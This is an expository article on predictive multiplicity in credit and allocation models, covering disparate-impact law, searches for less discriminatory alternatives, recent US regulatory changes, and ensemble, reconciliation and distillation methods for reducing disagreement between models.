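American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, such as using an applicant's race to make a decision, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. In a disparate-impact case, the person suing first shows that the practice produces a disparity, such as a lower approval rate for women. The company can reply that the practice serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. The person suing can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the same need.

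Black, Koepke and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that companies should have to search for less discriminatory models themselves. They reason that, because of multiplicity, an equally accurate but less discriminatory model almost always exists, but developers are unlikely to find it unless they look. They conclude that a company can't call a model with a disparate impact "necessary" if a reasonable effort would have produced a fairer one. They want courts to require a company that defends such a model to show that it searched before deployment, and regulators to make searching part of model development.

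This would shift work from the person suing to the company. As Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) explain in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, the person suing often has to produce the alternative, but lenders treat their models as trade secrets. Courts have rarely reached this stage of a lending case, so there is little guidance on what a search should involve.

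It is also unsettled how good the alternative must be. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) collects the positions of federal agencies up to that time. The housing department explicitly rejected a requirement that alternatives be "equally effective", while the standard in guidance on credit was sometimes equal and sometimes approximately equal effectiveness. In cases against the finance companies of Honda and Toyota, the consumer finance regulator proposed alternatives that would have cost the lenders some interest revenue. Researchers usually pick the tolerance that defines a Rashomon set for statistical reasons, but in this setting the choice is partly a legal question.

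Some lenders already search for fairer models among those that perform about equally well. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) draws on 35 interviews with people who work in or around fair lending. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest one whose performance was within 1% to 2% of the target. However, the paper also reports that search methods varied greatly between companies, and so did their chances of success as a result.

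### Searching every linear model for a fairer one

Gillis and colleagues developed a search that can also show when no fairer model exists. Like the method that Marx and colleagues used to compute ambiguity and discrepancy, it uses integer programming to search all linear classifiers. Given a lender's existing model f₀, it looks for the classifier f that solves

minimise gap(f), subject to FNR(f) ≤ FNR(f₀) and FPR(f) ≤ FPR(f₀).

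The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of would-be repayers whom the model refuses, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of would-be defaulters whom it approves. In the experiments, the gap is the difference in FNR between two groups.

The method limits both error rates because equally accurate models may not be equally profitable. Suppose a lender needs the profit from three good loans to make up for one default. In the previous section's four-fifths example, the model that approves both disputed applicants earns a profit on one loan and loses three times as much on the other, while the equally accurate model that refuses both applicants loses nothing.

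Gillis and colleagues ran 18 searches, using three public datasets, two types of existing model, and three lending situations, such as a change in how many borrowers repay. In every search they found a linear model with a smaller gap than the existing model, although they allowed error rates to rise by half a percentage point when the existing model was a random forest. In 14 searches, the solver proved within an hour that no linear model could do better on the same data. The gap was also smaller on fresh test data in 15 of the 18 searches.

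The table shows one search, on records from the credit-scoring company FICO. The existing model was a logistic regression, and the groups were people with and without much credit history.

| | Existing model, search data | Alternative, search data | Existing model, test data | Alternative, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between groups | 13.9 points | 3.3 points | 10.2 points | 2.3 points |
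| Repayers refused | 52.3% | 50.9% | 51.2% | 52.1% |
| Defaulters approved | 9.6% | 8.6% | 11.6% | 12.6% |

The smaller gap carried over to the test data, but the improvement in error rates did not. Only two of the 18 alternatives kept both error rates at or below those of the existing model. Some missed by a fraction of a point, but one alternative, tested on a small set of German credit records, approved 62% of defaulters, compared with 34% for the existing model, although it also refused fewer repayers. A lender could reasonably object that such a model does not meet its business needs. Gillis and colleagues say that a lender that finds an alternative should take it as a reason to rework its model, rather than simply adopt what the search returns.

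A search that finds no fairer model can rule out a fairer linear model that uses the same features, but only on the data searched. A nonlinear model or one with additional features might still be fairer.

### What a search cannot settle

Judging an alternative model is harder in court than during development. A developer can set aside data for a fair test, but by the time of a lawsuit both sides may have seen all the data. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) illustrates the problem with a rule that approves everyone in the lender's old records who repaid, rejects everyone in them who didn't, and approves every new applicant. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new data, so it beats any real model on both measures, but no lender could use it. A very flexible neural network can do nearly the same thing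 less obviously.

Some researchers conclude that numbers alone can't define a less discriminatory alternative. A court has to ask whether the proposed model can reasonably be expected to be as accurate and less discriminatory on future applicants, and it should be more skeptical of a complicated model than a simple one. The court also has to decide which data to consider. Suppose a bank picks one of two models that look identical in development, and a year of real applications shows that the other would have had a smaller disparity. Holding the bank liable would punish it for something it could not have known, but ignoring the new data would leave the worse model in use.

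A company can correctly argue that reducing the disparity would lower accuracy only if its model is already very accurate. Suppose 80 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women would repay a loan. A perfect model would approve exactly these people, so the approval rates would differ by 20 percentage points. Closing that gap requires at least 20 mistakes, such as refusing 20 men who would repay, which leaves an accuracy of 90%. So for any model that is at most 90% accurate, some set of decisions is at least as accurate and has no gap. Laufer and colleagues prove a general version of this result, but they caution that a company may be unable to find such decisions, because doing so can require knowing who will repay.

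A company could also say that the search is too difficult. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory set of decisions is NP-hard, even for a company that knows the whole population, but they show that such a company could efficiently get as close to the best solution as it liked. Difficulty is therefore a weak excuse if the law requires only a noticeably better alternative.

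A simple search trains 100 similar models, picks the one with the smallest disparity on one set of data, and measures that model's disparity on another. On census income data, searching among decision trees retrained on random resamples reduced the gap in selection rates between groups by 4.5 percentage points on average. For random forests, the reduction was about one point with resampling and 0.6 points when only the random seed changed, and the forests' performance improved slightly. On the German credit data, which has few records and had little disparity to begin with, the search achieved no significant reduction. These results support the claim that fairer models of equal accuracy are often available, but not the stronger claim that one almost always is.

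Even an honest search will usually reject some models that later turn out to be fairer. On the census data, the selected random forest was the fairest of the 100 on new data only 30% to 37% of the time. On the German data, the search picked the fairest model less than 2% of the time, about as often as a random guess would. Laufer and colleagues therefore advise against punishing companies for rejecting a model that later proved less discriminatory. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether any less discriminatory alternative exists. The test assumes that none does unless the data show otherwise, so a negative result may only mean that there were too few data to detect one.

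### The law in December 2026

Much of the federal support for a duty to search has disappeared since researchers proposed it. An executive order on 23 April 2025 directed federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) then expressly eliminated disparate impact as a basis for liability under the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. The regulation had recognised disparate impact since 1977. The CFPB proposed the change in November 2025 and published the final rule on 22 April 2026, and the rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.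 The CFPB's reason, according to WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*, was that the wording of the Act, unlike that of some other discrimination laws, does not provide for such liability. On 7 August 2026, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims.

Courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the Act. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the changes, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. It was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The rule also does not amend the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. The Supreme Court confirmed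 in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under that law, as Gillis and colleagues note.

Some states are moving the other way. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down (Romero, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, 4 September 2026). The association says the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids.

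That objection could also apply to searches for less discriminatory models, since a lender has to compare approval rates by race to pick the fairest. Black and colleagues cite the legal scholar Pauline Kim's reply that multiplicity leaves no single correct model to serve as a baseline. An applicant whom the fairer model refuses has not lost a loan they were entitled to, because nobody is entitled to have the lender choose a particular model over an equally accurate one. If courts accept this argument, lenders could search for fairer models even where no agency requires it.

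### Does a single arbitrary refusal need a justification?

A fairer model still refuses some people whom another good model would approve. Creel and Hellman argued in 2022 that such arbitrariness is a serious wrong mainly when many institutions repeat it. A borrower refused because of a quirk in one lender's model can go elsewhere, but if every lender uses that model, the borrower cannot get credit from any of them.

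On this view, disagreement between models can protect people from being refused everywhere. Suppose 30% of good models would approve a certain borrower. If five lenders all use the same randomly chosen model, there is a 70% chance that all five refuse. If each lender independently picks its own good model at random, that chance is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

Black and colleagues object that even a single consequential decision needs a justification. They argue that American credit laws aim to prevent careless decisions by each lender, whether or not the applicant has alternatives. They also cite the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who discuss a study of 500,000 credit files. In that study, 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three credit bureaus, which Citron and Pasquale take as evidence that many of the scores are arbitrary. Creel and Hellman's argument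 suggests a more favourable view of these differences, since a borrower with a low score at one bureau may have a better one at another.

The two sides partly mean different things by "arbitrary". In *Allocation Multiplicity*, which Creel co-wrote, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that Creel and Hellman call a model arbitrary only if it does not serve the decision-maker's purposes. By that definition, no model in the Rashomon set is arbitrary. But Jain and colleagues agree that relying on a single model can be unfair for other reasons, such as its repeated use at scale.

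The rest of the dispute depends on whether people can seek a decision elsewhere. A borrower can try several lenders, but a defendant can't choose another court, and a Catalan prisoner can't ask a second prison service for a risk score. In such cases a single decision can do all the harm that Creel and Hellman attribute to repetition. Even when there are many institutions, the shared errors of language models from different companies suggest that their models may not give people independent second chances.

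Predictions can also be more arbitrary for some groups than for others, as they were for African-American defendants in the COMPAS data. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* that under Canadian law, an employer's hiring model may be discriminatory if its predictions are more arbitrary for a protected group. They add that the choice of model can affect people who never receive a prediction, because some equally good models leak more information than others about the people in their training data.

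### The case for lotteries

If only chance separates two candidate models, an institution could admit this and choose between them at random. According to Jain and colleagues, Creel and Hellman suggest that each decision-maker pick its model at random from the Rashomon set. An earlier proposal by Jain and others uses good models to find the people whose predictions vary most, and randomises the decisions for those people. The moral argument is that people with equal claims to something scarce deserve equal chances of getting it, whereas a fixed model favours the same person each time they apply.

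Black and colleagues think the right kind of randomness depends on the setting. For low-stakes, frequent decisions, such as which advertisement to show, they suggest choosing a model at random each time. For hiring and lending, they suggest that each company choose one model at random and apply it to everyone, so that decisions are consistent within a company but can vary between companies. They think a government agency should avoid both kinds of randomness because it has a special duty to be consistent.

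Gillis and colleagues object on practical grounds to fresh draws in lending, because a refused applicant could keep applying. With a 30% chance of approval each time, someone who applied five times would have an 83% chance of being approved at least once. A lender could prevent this by making one draw per person and keeping the result.

Lotteries can also cost money, because a randomly drawn model usually makes more mistakes than a majority vote of the models. For example, if 30% of good models would approve any given applicant in a group of 100, a majority vote refuses all 100. A lottery that gives each applicant a 30% chance approves 30 on average. If 30 of the 100 would repay, then on average nine of those approved repay and 21 default. Few lenders would accept 21 defaults so that nine more people could get loans they can repay.

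A lottery has a much smaller downside when there are more qualified people than places. If a hospital has ten places on a programme and knows of 25 equally qualified patients, it can fill the places with qualified patients in more than three million ways. A lottery then gives each patient a chance without admitting anyone less qualified.

### Qualified people whom no model selects

Jain and colleagues call the existence of many equally good selections "allocation multiplicity". They tested how much of this variety appears in the selections made by good models, using a simulated care programme with limited places and data modelled on the records of a large American hospital. In one setting, there were 250 places for 1,000 patients, about 320 of whom qualified because they would have several chronic illnesses in the following year. They collected roughly 1,000 or more near-best models with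 each of four methods, including retraining on resampled data and perturbing the weights of a network. Each model selected the 250 patients it rated most likely to qualify.

Depending on the method, 15% to 30% of the qualified patients were not selected by any model. About 87% of the patients in a typical selection were qualified, so each selection had to leave out roughly 32% of those who qualified. This means that between about half and nearly all of the qualified patients left out of a selection were also left out by every other sampled model. Any two models' selections agreed on 95% to 99% of patients, compared with 80% for two selections drawn at random from all those with the same number of qualified patients.

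Searching these models for a fairer selection had limited success. In the fairest selections that the four methods found, Black patients had on average 12% to 19% more chronic illnesses than white patients, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get a place. Jain and colleagues constructed an equally good selection in which Black patients had 14% fewer chronic illnesses than white patients.

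The comparison relies on knowing who would become ill, which a hospital does not know when it fills its places. If the hospital picked low-rated patients at random, it would probably select fewer qualified people. The comparison therefore measures what the hospital could achieve with better information, not with the information it had. Good models outside the sample might also have selected a few of the excluded patients.

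Choosing a different model or drawing one at random makes no difference to patients whom every good model rates poorly. Jain and colleagues recommend collecting more information that might reveal which of these patients are qualified, and being prepared to compensate people whose claims the programme failed to meet.

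## How can the disagreement be reduced?

A developer with several conflicting models can combine them, or correct them until they agree, instead of picking one. Agreement is easy to achieve if the models can share wrong answers; for example, two models that refuse every applicant never disagree. A useful method also has to keep predictions accurate, use a reasonable amount of computation, and work when new cases differ from the training data.

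The simplest method is a majority vote. Suppose 70% of training runs predict that a certain applicant will repay, so two single models disagree about the applicant 42% of the time. If a bank trains five models and lets them vote, the vote predicts repayment when at least three of them do, which happens with probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.837.

Two independent five-model votes therefore disagree about 27% of the time (2 × 0.837 × 0.163). With 25 models in each vote, they disagree about 3% of the time.

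Voting does not reduce disagreement for an applicant on whom the runs split evenly. Each vote is then as likely to go one way as the other, so two votes disagree half the time however many models take part. When the split is nearly even, disagreement falls slowly as models are added. If 55% of runs predict repayment, it takes about 375 models in each vote to bring disagreement down to 5%.

A majority vote among models usually makes fewer mistakes than a single model, but it is more likely to repeat a mistake that most training runs make. If 70% of runs are wrong about an applicant, a single model is right 30% of the time and a five-model vote is right only 16% of the time. Five models also take about five times as much computation to train and run as one. Banerjee and colleagues point out that cost, speed and licensing often keep ensembles small, so two ensembles from the same training procedure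 can still disagree.

### Abstaining from close votes

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, propose that an ensemble abstain when its vote is too close. A statistical test compares the votes for the two leading classes with tosses of a fair coin. If the coin would produce a split at least as uneven more than 5% of the time, the ensemble abstains. An ensemble of ten models therefore needs a vote of at least 9 to 1 to make a prediction, and an ensemble of 20 needs at least 15 to 5. An ensemble of five always abstains, because five coin tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time.

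For any input, the ensemble has at most a 5% chance of returning a different class from the one most training runs would predict, and the chance is often far lower. For the applicant for whom 70% of runs predict repayment, a ten-model ensemble abstains 85% of the time and predicts default about once in 7,000 times.

The table shows results for networks that differed only in their random seeds. A case counts as contested if at least two single networks in a sample disagreed about it. In the last column, every abstention counts as a mistake.

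| Dataset | Contested cases | Abstentions, 10 models | Abstentions, 20 models | Accuracy, ordinary vote of 20 | Accuracy, selective vote of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 57.0% | 29.1% | 16.5% | 74.7% | 66.4% |
| Census income | 8.7% | 4.3% | 2.4% | 84.2% | 83.0% |
| Taiwanese credit | 8.2% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 82.2% | 81.0% |
| Warfarin dosing | 9.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 68.8% | 67.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6.1% | 5.9% | 3.6% | 92.0% | 90.2% |

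With ten or more models, no two selective ensembles gave conflicting predictions for any test case. That result almost certainly leaves out cases in which only one ensemble abstained. For the applicant above, this would happen about a quarter of the time with ten models, so one bank might approve the loan automatically while another sends the application to a loan officer.

Selective ensembles were more accurate on the cases they decided. On the German credit data, an ensemble of 20 models classified about 80% of those cases correctly, compared with 75% of all cases for an ordinary vote. But someone has to decide the 16.5% of cases the ensemble leaves undecided, in addition to the work of training 20 networks. A prediction can also pass the ensemble's test and be wrong, because the test measures only whether most runs agree.

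### Using disagreement to find mistakes

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) uses disagreements between models to improve the models themselves, which voting leaves unchanged. Although nobody can observe a single applicant's probability of repaying, lenders' records can be used to count how many people in a large group repaid. If two models predict very different average repayment rates for the group, at least one must be wrong, and comparing both predictions with the actual rate shows which.

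The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Find everyone for whom the two predictions differ by more than a chosen margin, ε. Stop if they make up less than a chosen share of the population, α.
2. Divide these people into two groups, according to which model gives the higher prediction.
3. In each group, compare each model's average prediction with the share of people who actually repaid.
4. Find the model and group with the largest error, measured as the group's share of the population times the squared gap. Shift that model's predictions for the whole group by the size of the gap.

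Suppose model A gives 200 of 1,000 applicants an 80% chance of repaying, model B gives the same 200 a 50% chance, and the models agree on everyone else. If 110 of the 200 (55%) repaid, A is off by 25 points and B by five. The procedure lowers A's predictions for the group to 55%, which leaves the models five points apart. A's mean squared error over all 1,000 applicants falls by 0.2 × 0.25² = 0.0125.

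Every round must produce some improvement. As long as a share α of people have predictions that differ by more than ε, one of the two groups contains at least half of them. The models' averages in that group differ by more than ε, so at least one is off by ε/2 or more. Correcting it lowers that model's squared error by at least

(α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8,

or half that after the algorithm rounds the correction. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the process has to end. When it does, neither model has a higher squared error than before, and they differ by more than ε for less than a share α of the population.

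The 100-point example from the first section shows how this removes multiplicity. One of the best linear classifiers is wrong about the points with both features, and another is wrong about the points with neither. Reconciliation corrects each in turn, and both become right about all 100 points, which no linear classifier can be. Roth and colleagues argue that multiplicity arises because developers restrict themselves to a fixed class of models, and reconciliation can produce models outside that class.

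The procedure guarantees that the models will agree, but not that they will be correct. Suppose the second classifier is instead wrong about the points with only the first feature. The first classifier answers "yes" for those points and for the points with both features, while the second answers "no" for all of them, so the procedure treats these 50 points as one group. Half of the correct answers are "yes", so both models end up predicting 50% for every point in the group. This halves their squared error and makes them agree completely, but they now predict 50% for points whose correct answers are certain.

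Reconciliation requires known outcomes for people whose records were not used to train either model. The number of people needed grows roughly as 1/(α³ε²), where α is the share of people for whom the models are allowed to differ by more than ε. It does not depend on how complex the models are. If α is 5% and ε is 20 percentage points, the expression equals 200,000, before including constants and smaller factors.

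The procedure has worked with much less data. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, applied it 4,517 times to pairs of models on five datasets with these values of α and ε. They used a fifth of each dataset for the corrections, only about 200 people in the German credit data. Every run finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limit averaged about 2,800. Disagreements of more than 20 points on the test data almost always disappeared, and the models' errors generally fell.

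To combine many models, Behzad and colleagues reconciled two, kept one of the results, reconciled it with a third, and so on. This requires no retraining, but developers must make a new arbitrary choice about the order of the models, which affects the results. On census income data, one order gave a final squared error of 0.155 and another gave 0.146. On COMPAS, measures of disagreement among the reconciled models differed by more than 0.1 between some orders.

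The combined model's squared error was on average 0.032 lower than that of a majority vote. That comparison is probably biased towards reconciliation, because a vote gives only "yes" or "no" and squared error penalises a confident mistake heavily. On the one dataset with a numerical outcome, averaging the models gave an error 0.13 lower than reconciling them.

Two predictions that agree to within 20 points can still fall on opposite sides of a lender's cutoff and lead to different decisions. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) extends the procedure so that the models also approximately agree on the best action for each person. For the few people on whom models still disagree, Roth and colleagues suggest paying for expert review or using the more favourable prediction.

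### Correcting a whole set of models

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) combines a version of reconciliation with two other corrections and applies them to the best 25 models from a pool that includes logistic regressions, tree-based models and neural networks.

Outlier correction finds recorded outcomes that strongly contradict the models' average prediction. It reverses these outcomes in the training data and retrains the models. In the validation data, which the developer sets aside for making corrections, it replaces them with the average prediction. Local patching compares each model's predictions with the recorded outcomes for the people in the validation data who are most similar to the person being predicted. If the model's errors on those people mostly go in one direction, local patching shifts the prediction to compensate,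 unless that would raise the model's squared error on them.

Their version of reconciliation starts with the pairs of models that disagree most. It shifts the predictions of the less accurate model in each pair partly towards the observed outcomes and partly towards the original average of all 25 models, and keeps the change only if the error falls by a set amount. It then applies the same shift to new cases where the same two models disagree in the same direction.

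The table shows results as relative changes from those obtained by simply averaging the 25 models. Disagreement is the share of cases on which two models' probabilities differ by more than five percentage points, averaged over all pairs of models.

| Dataset | Accuracy, reconciliation only | Disagreement, reconciliation only | Accuracy, all three | Disagreement, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | +0.28% | −99.7% | +0.25% | −98.8% |
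| COMPAS | −0.73% | −99.8% | −0.74% | −99.0% |
| Moving home | +0.99% | −90.5% | +0.91% | −87.7% |
| Travel to work | +2.58% | −96.1% | +2.42% | −95.6% |

Reconciliation accounted for nearly all of the reduction in disagreement. Local patching alone reduced disagreement by only 19% to 40% and lowered accuracy on all four datasets. Haghighat and colleagues think this may be because they used only five neighbours. When they combined reconciliation with outlier correction but left out patching, disagreement fell by only 57% to 67%.

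They still favour combinations that include patching, because it brought predictions closer to the outcomes of similar people. But their measure of closeness gives overconfident predictions better scores. It averages the absolute difference between a prediction and each neighbour's outcome, recorded as 0 or 1, so a lower score is better. If 70% of an applicant's neighbours repaid, a prediction of 70% scores 0.42, while a prediction of 100% scores 0.30. Majority voting, which tends to give more extreme predictions than averaging, had the best score on every dataset. The results therefore support reconciliation more strongly than they support the other two corrections.

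Unlike reconciliation, patching can address an error that all the models share. If all 25 models underestimate repayment by the same group, they do not disagree about it, so reconciliation has nothing to correct. Outlier correction could make such an error worse by treating the group's actual repayments as recording errors, reversing them, and training the next models on the altered records.

### Larger models that agree without correction

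*Model Agreement via Anchoring*, from February 2026, asks when models agree without any correction, even if their developers used separate samples of data. The argument starts from an identity. If two models have mean squared errors M₁ and M₂, and the average of their predictions has error M̄, then the mean squared difference between them is

D = 2 × (M₁ + M₂ − 2M̄).

For example, two models described earlier predicted 0.5 and 1.5 for a case whose true value was 1. Each has a squared error of 0.25 and the average of their predictions has none, so D is 1, which matches the squared difference between the two predictions.

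If two models disagree strongly, averaging them must therefore reduce the error a lot. The average of two networks with n hidden units each is itself a network with 2n units, because the two can run side by side. So if even the best network with 2n units is barely more accurate than the best with n, two near-best networks with n units cannot disagree much:

D ≤ 4 × (best error with n units − best error with 2n units + ε),

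where ε is how far each trained network may fall short of the best one of its size.

The same kind of limit holds for regression trees when their permitted depth doubles. It also holds for stacking, which fits a regression to the predictions of separately trained models, when the number of models doubles. For gradient boosting, which adds small models one at a time to reduce the remaining error, the limit shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of models added.

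The practical advice is to keep doubling a model's size until the error on held-out data stops falling much. A developer who wants accuracy would do this anyway, so it may require little extra computation. But the limit on disagreement is useful only if the error barely changes with each doubling. If doubling lowers the best error from 0.200 to 0.195, predicted probabilities could still typically differ by 14 percentage points. Guaranteeing a typical gap of no more than five points requires a drop of no more than about 0.0006, even if training always finds the best network. Real training may find networks that are well short of the best.

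Models can agree without being accurate. If applicants' records contained no useful information, every good model would predict the average repayment rate for everyone. The models would agree completely, and a larger model would be no more accurate.

### Staying close to the old model

A company that replaces a working model often cares more about churn, the changes in individual predictions between the old model and the new one, than about what other training runs would have predicted. These changes can disrupt other systems, and the company may have to pay people to check which model was right.

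Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, reduce churn by training the new model partly to imitate the old one, a technique known as distillation. The target for each training case is

λ × recorded outcome + (1 − λ) × old model's prediction,

where λ is between 0 and 1. If a borrower repaid and the old model gave a 60% chance of that, the target with λ = 0.5 is 80%. Jiang and colleagues prove that this is approximately equivalent to minimising error subject to a limit on churn. The developer tries several values of λ and keeps the most accurate model that stays within the limit.

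In their experiments, distillation did considerably better than an earlier method that used the old model's prediction only when it matched the recorded outcome. A good prediction can fail to match by chance, so ignoring predictions that don't match can bias the new model. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) also describes distillation as the most efficient kind of method. Some alternatives require changes to the old model's training, which is impractical once a company has deployed it, and another requires an ensemble for both the old and the new model.

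But the new model keeps some of the old one's mistakes. If 90% of a group repay and the old model predicted 60%, the best model with λ = 0.5 predicts 75%. Low churn may be worth this error if the old model was good, but the original choice of model is still just as arbitrary.

### Why a fixed seed is not enough

Fixing the random seed is the easiest way to make a result repeatable. If the data, software and hardware also behave identically, training produces the same model every time, without any change in accuracy. But suppose 30% of seeds would lead a bank's model to approve an applicant, and the bank permanently uses one that leads to refusal. The refusal is now repeatable, but it still depends on a number unrelated to the applicant. The bank has in effect held a lottery once and kept the result, without deciding that a lottery was appropriate.

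This repeatability is also easily lost. Summers and Dinneen found that tiny arithmetic differences can produce as much disagreement as a new seed. Black, Leino and Fredrikson trained networks that differed only in which single record they left out of the training data, a far smaller change than a bank makes by adding new customers to its records every month. For 26% of the German credit cases, at least two of the 24 networks disagreed. The figure for the other datasets was 3% to 6%.

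Some specially designed algorithms usually produce exactly the same model from two different samples of data, provided both runs share the same random choices. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* explains that these algorithms often need far more data and computation than ordinary training, and that they cannot learn some problems that ordinary algorithms can.

### When the data change

Models that perform alike on familiar data may differ on unfamiliar data, as D'Amour and colleagues showed with pixelated photographs. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* cites more encouraging evidence from Baek and colleagues (2022), who found that, in some cases, agreement between models on shifted data rose steadily with their agreement on ordinary data.

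Selective ensembles have the strongest guarantee here. Their 5% limit applies to each input separately and depends only on how the networks vary, so it also holds for pixelated photographs. If the networks disagree on these images, the ensemble will abstain more often. But the limit does not apply to accuracy. If all the networks misclassified pixelated images in the same way, the ensemble would still give the wrong answer.

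The guarantees for reconciliation and anchoring hold only on average over the population that supplied the data. A mean squared difference of 0.01 could mean that two models agree perfectly about 99% of applicants and give opposite predictions, 0% and 100%, for the other 1%. If that group grows to 10% of applicants, the mean squared difference rises to 0.1. Roth and colleagues similarly warn that people who are rare in an unrepresentative sample may be common in reality. Distillation has the same weakness, because a developer can check churn only on the available cases.

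Reconciled models may also keep agreeing after they have become wrong. In the example above, both models ended up within five points of the group's 55% repayment rate. If a recession lowers that rate to 35%, their predictions will still be close to each other, and comparing them will not reveal that both are now too high.

Roth and colleagues describe a way to find mistakes without a second model. The developer keeps a set of cases with known outcomes and invites objections to the model. Anyone can name a group, such as seasonal workers, and claim that the model's predictions for that group are wrong on average. If the group is large enough and the cases support the claim, the developer corrects those predictions. The developer can use one set of cases to settle a very large number of objections, but if all the cases date from before the recession, they will support the old predictions.
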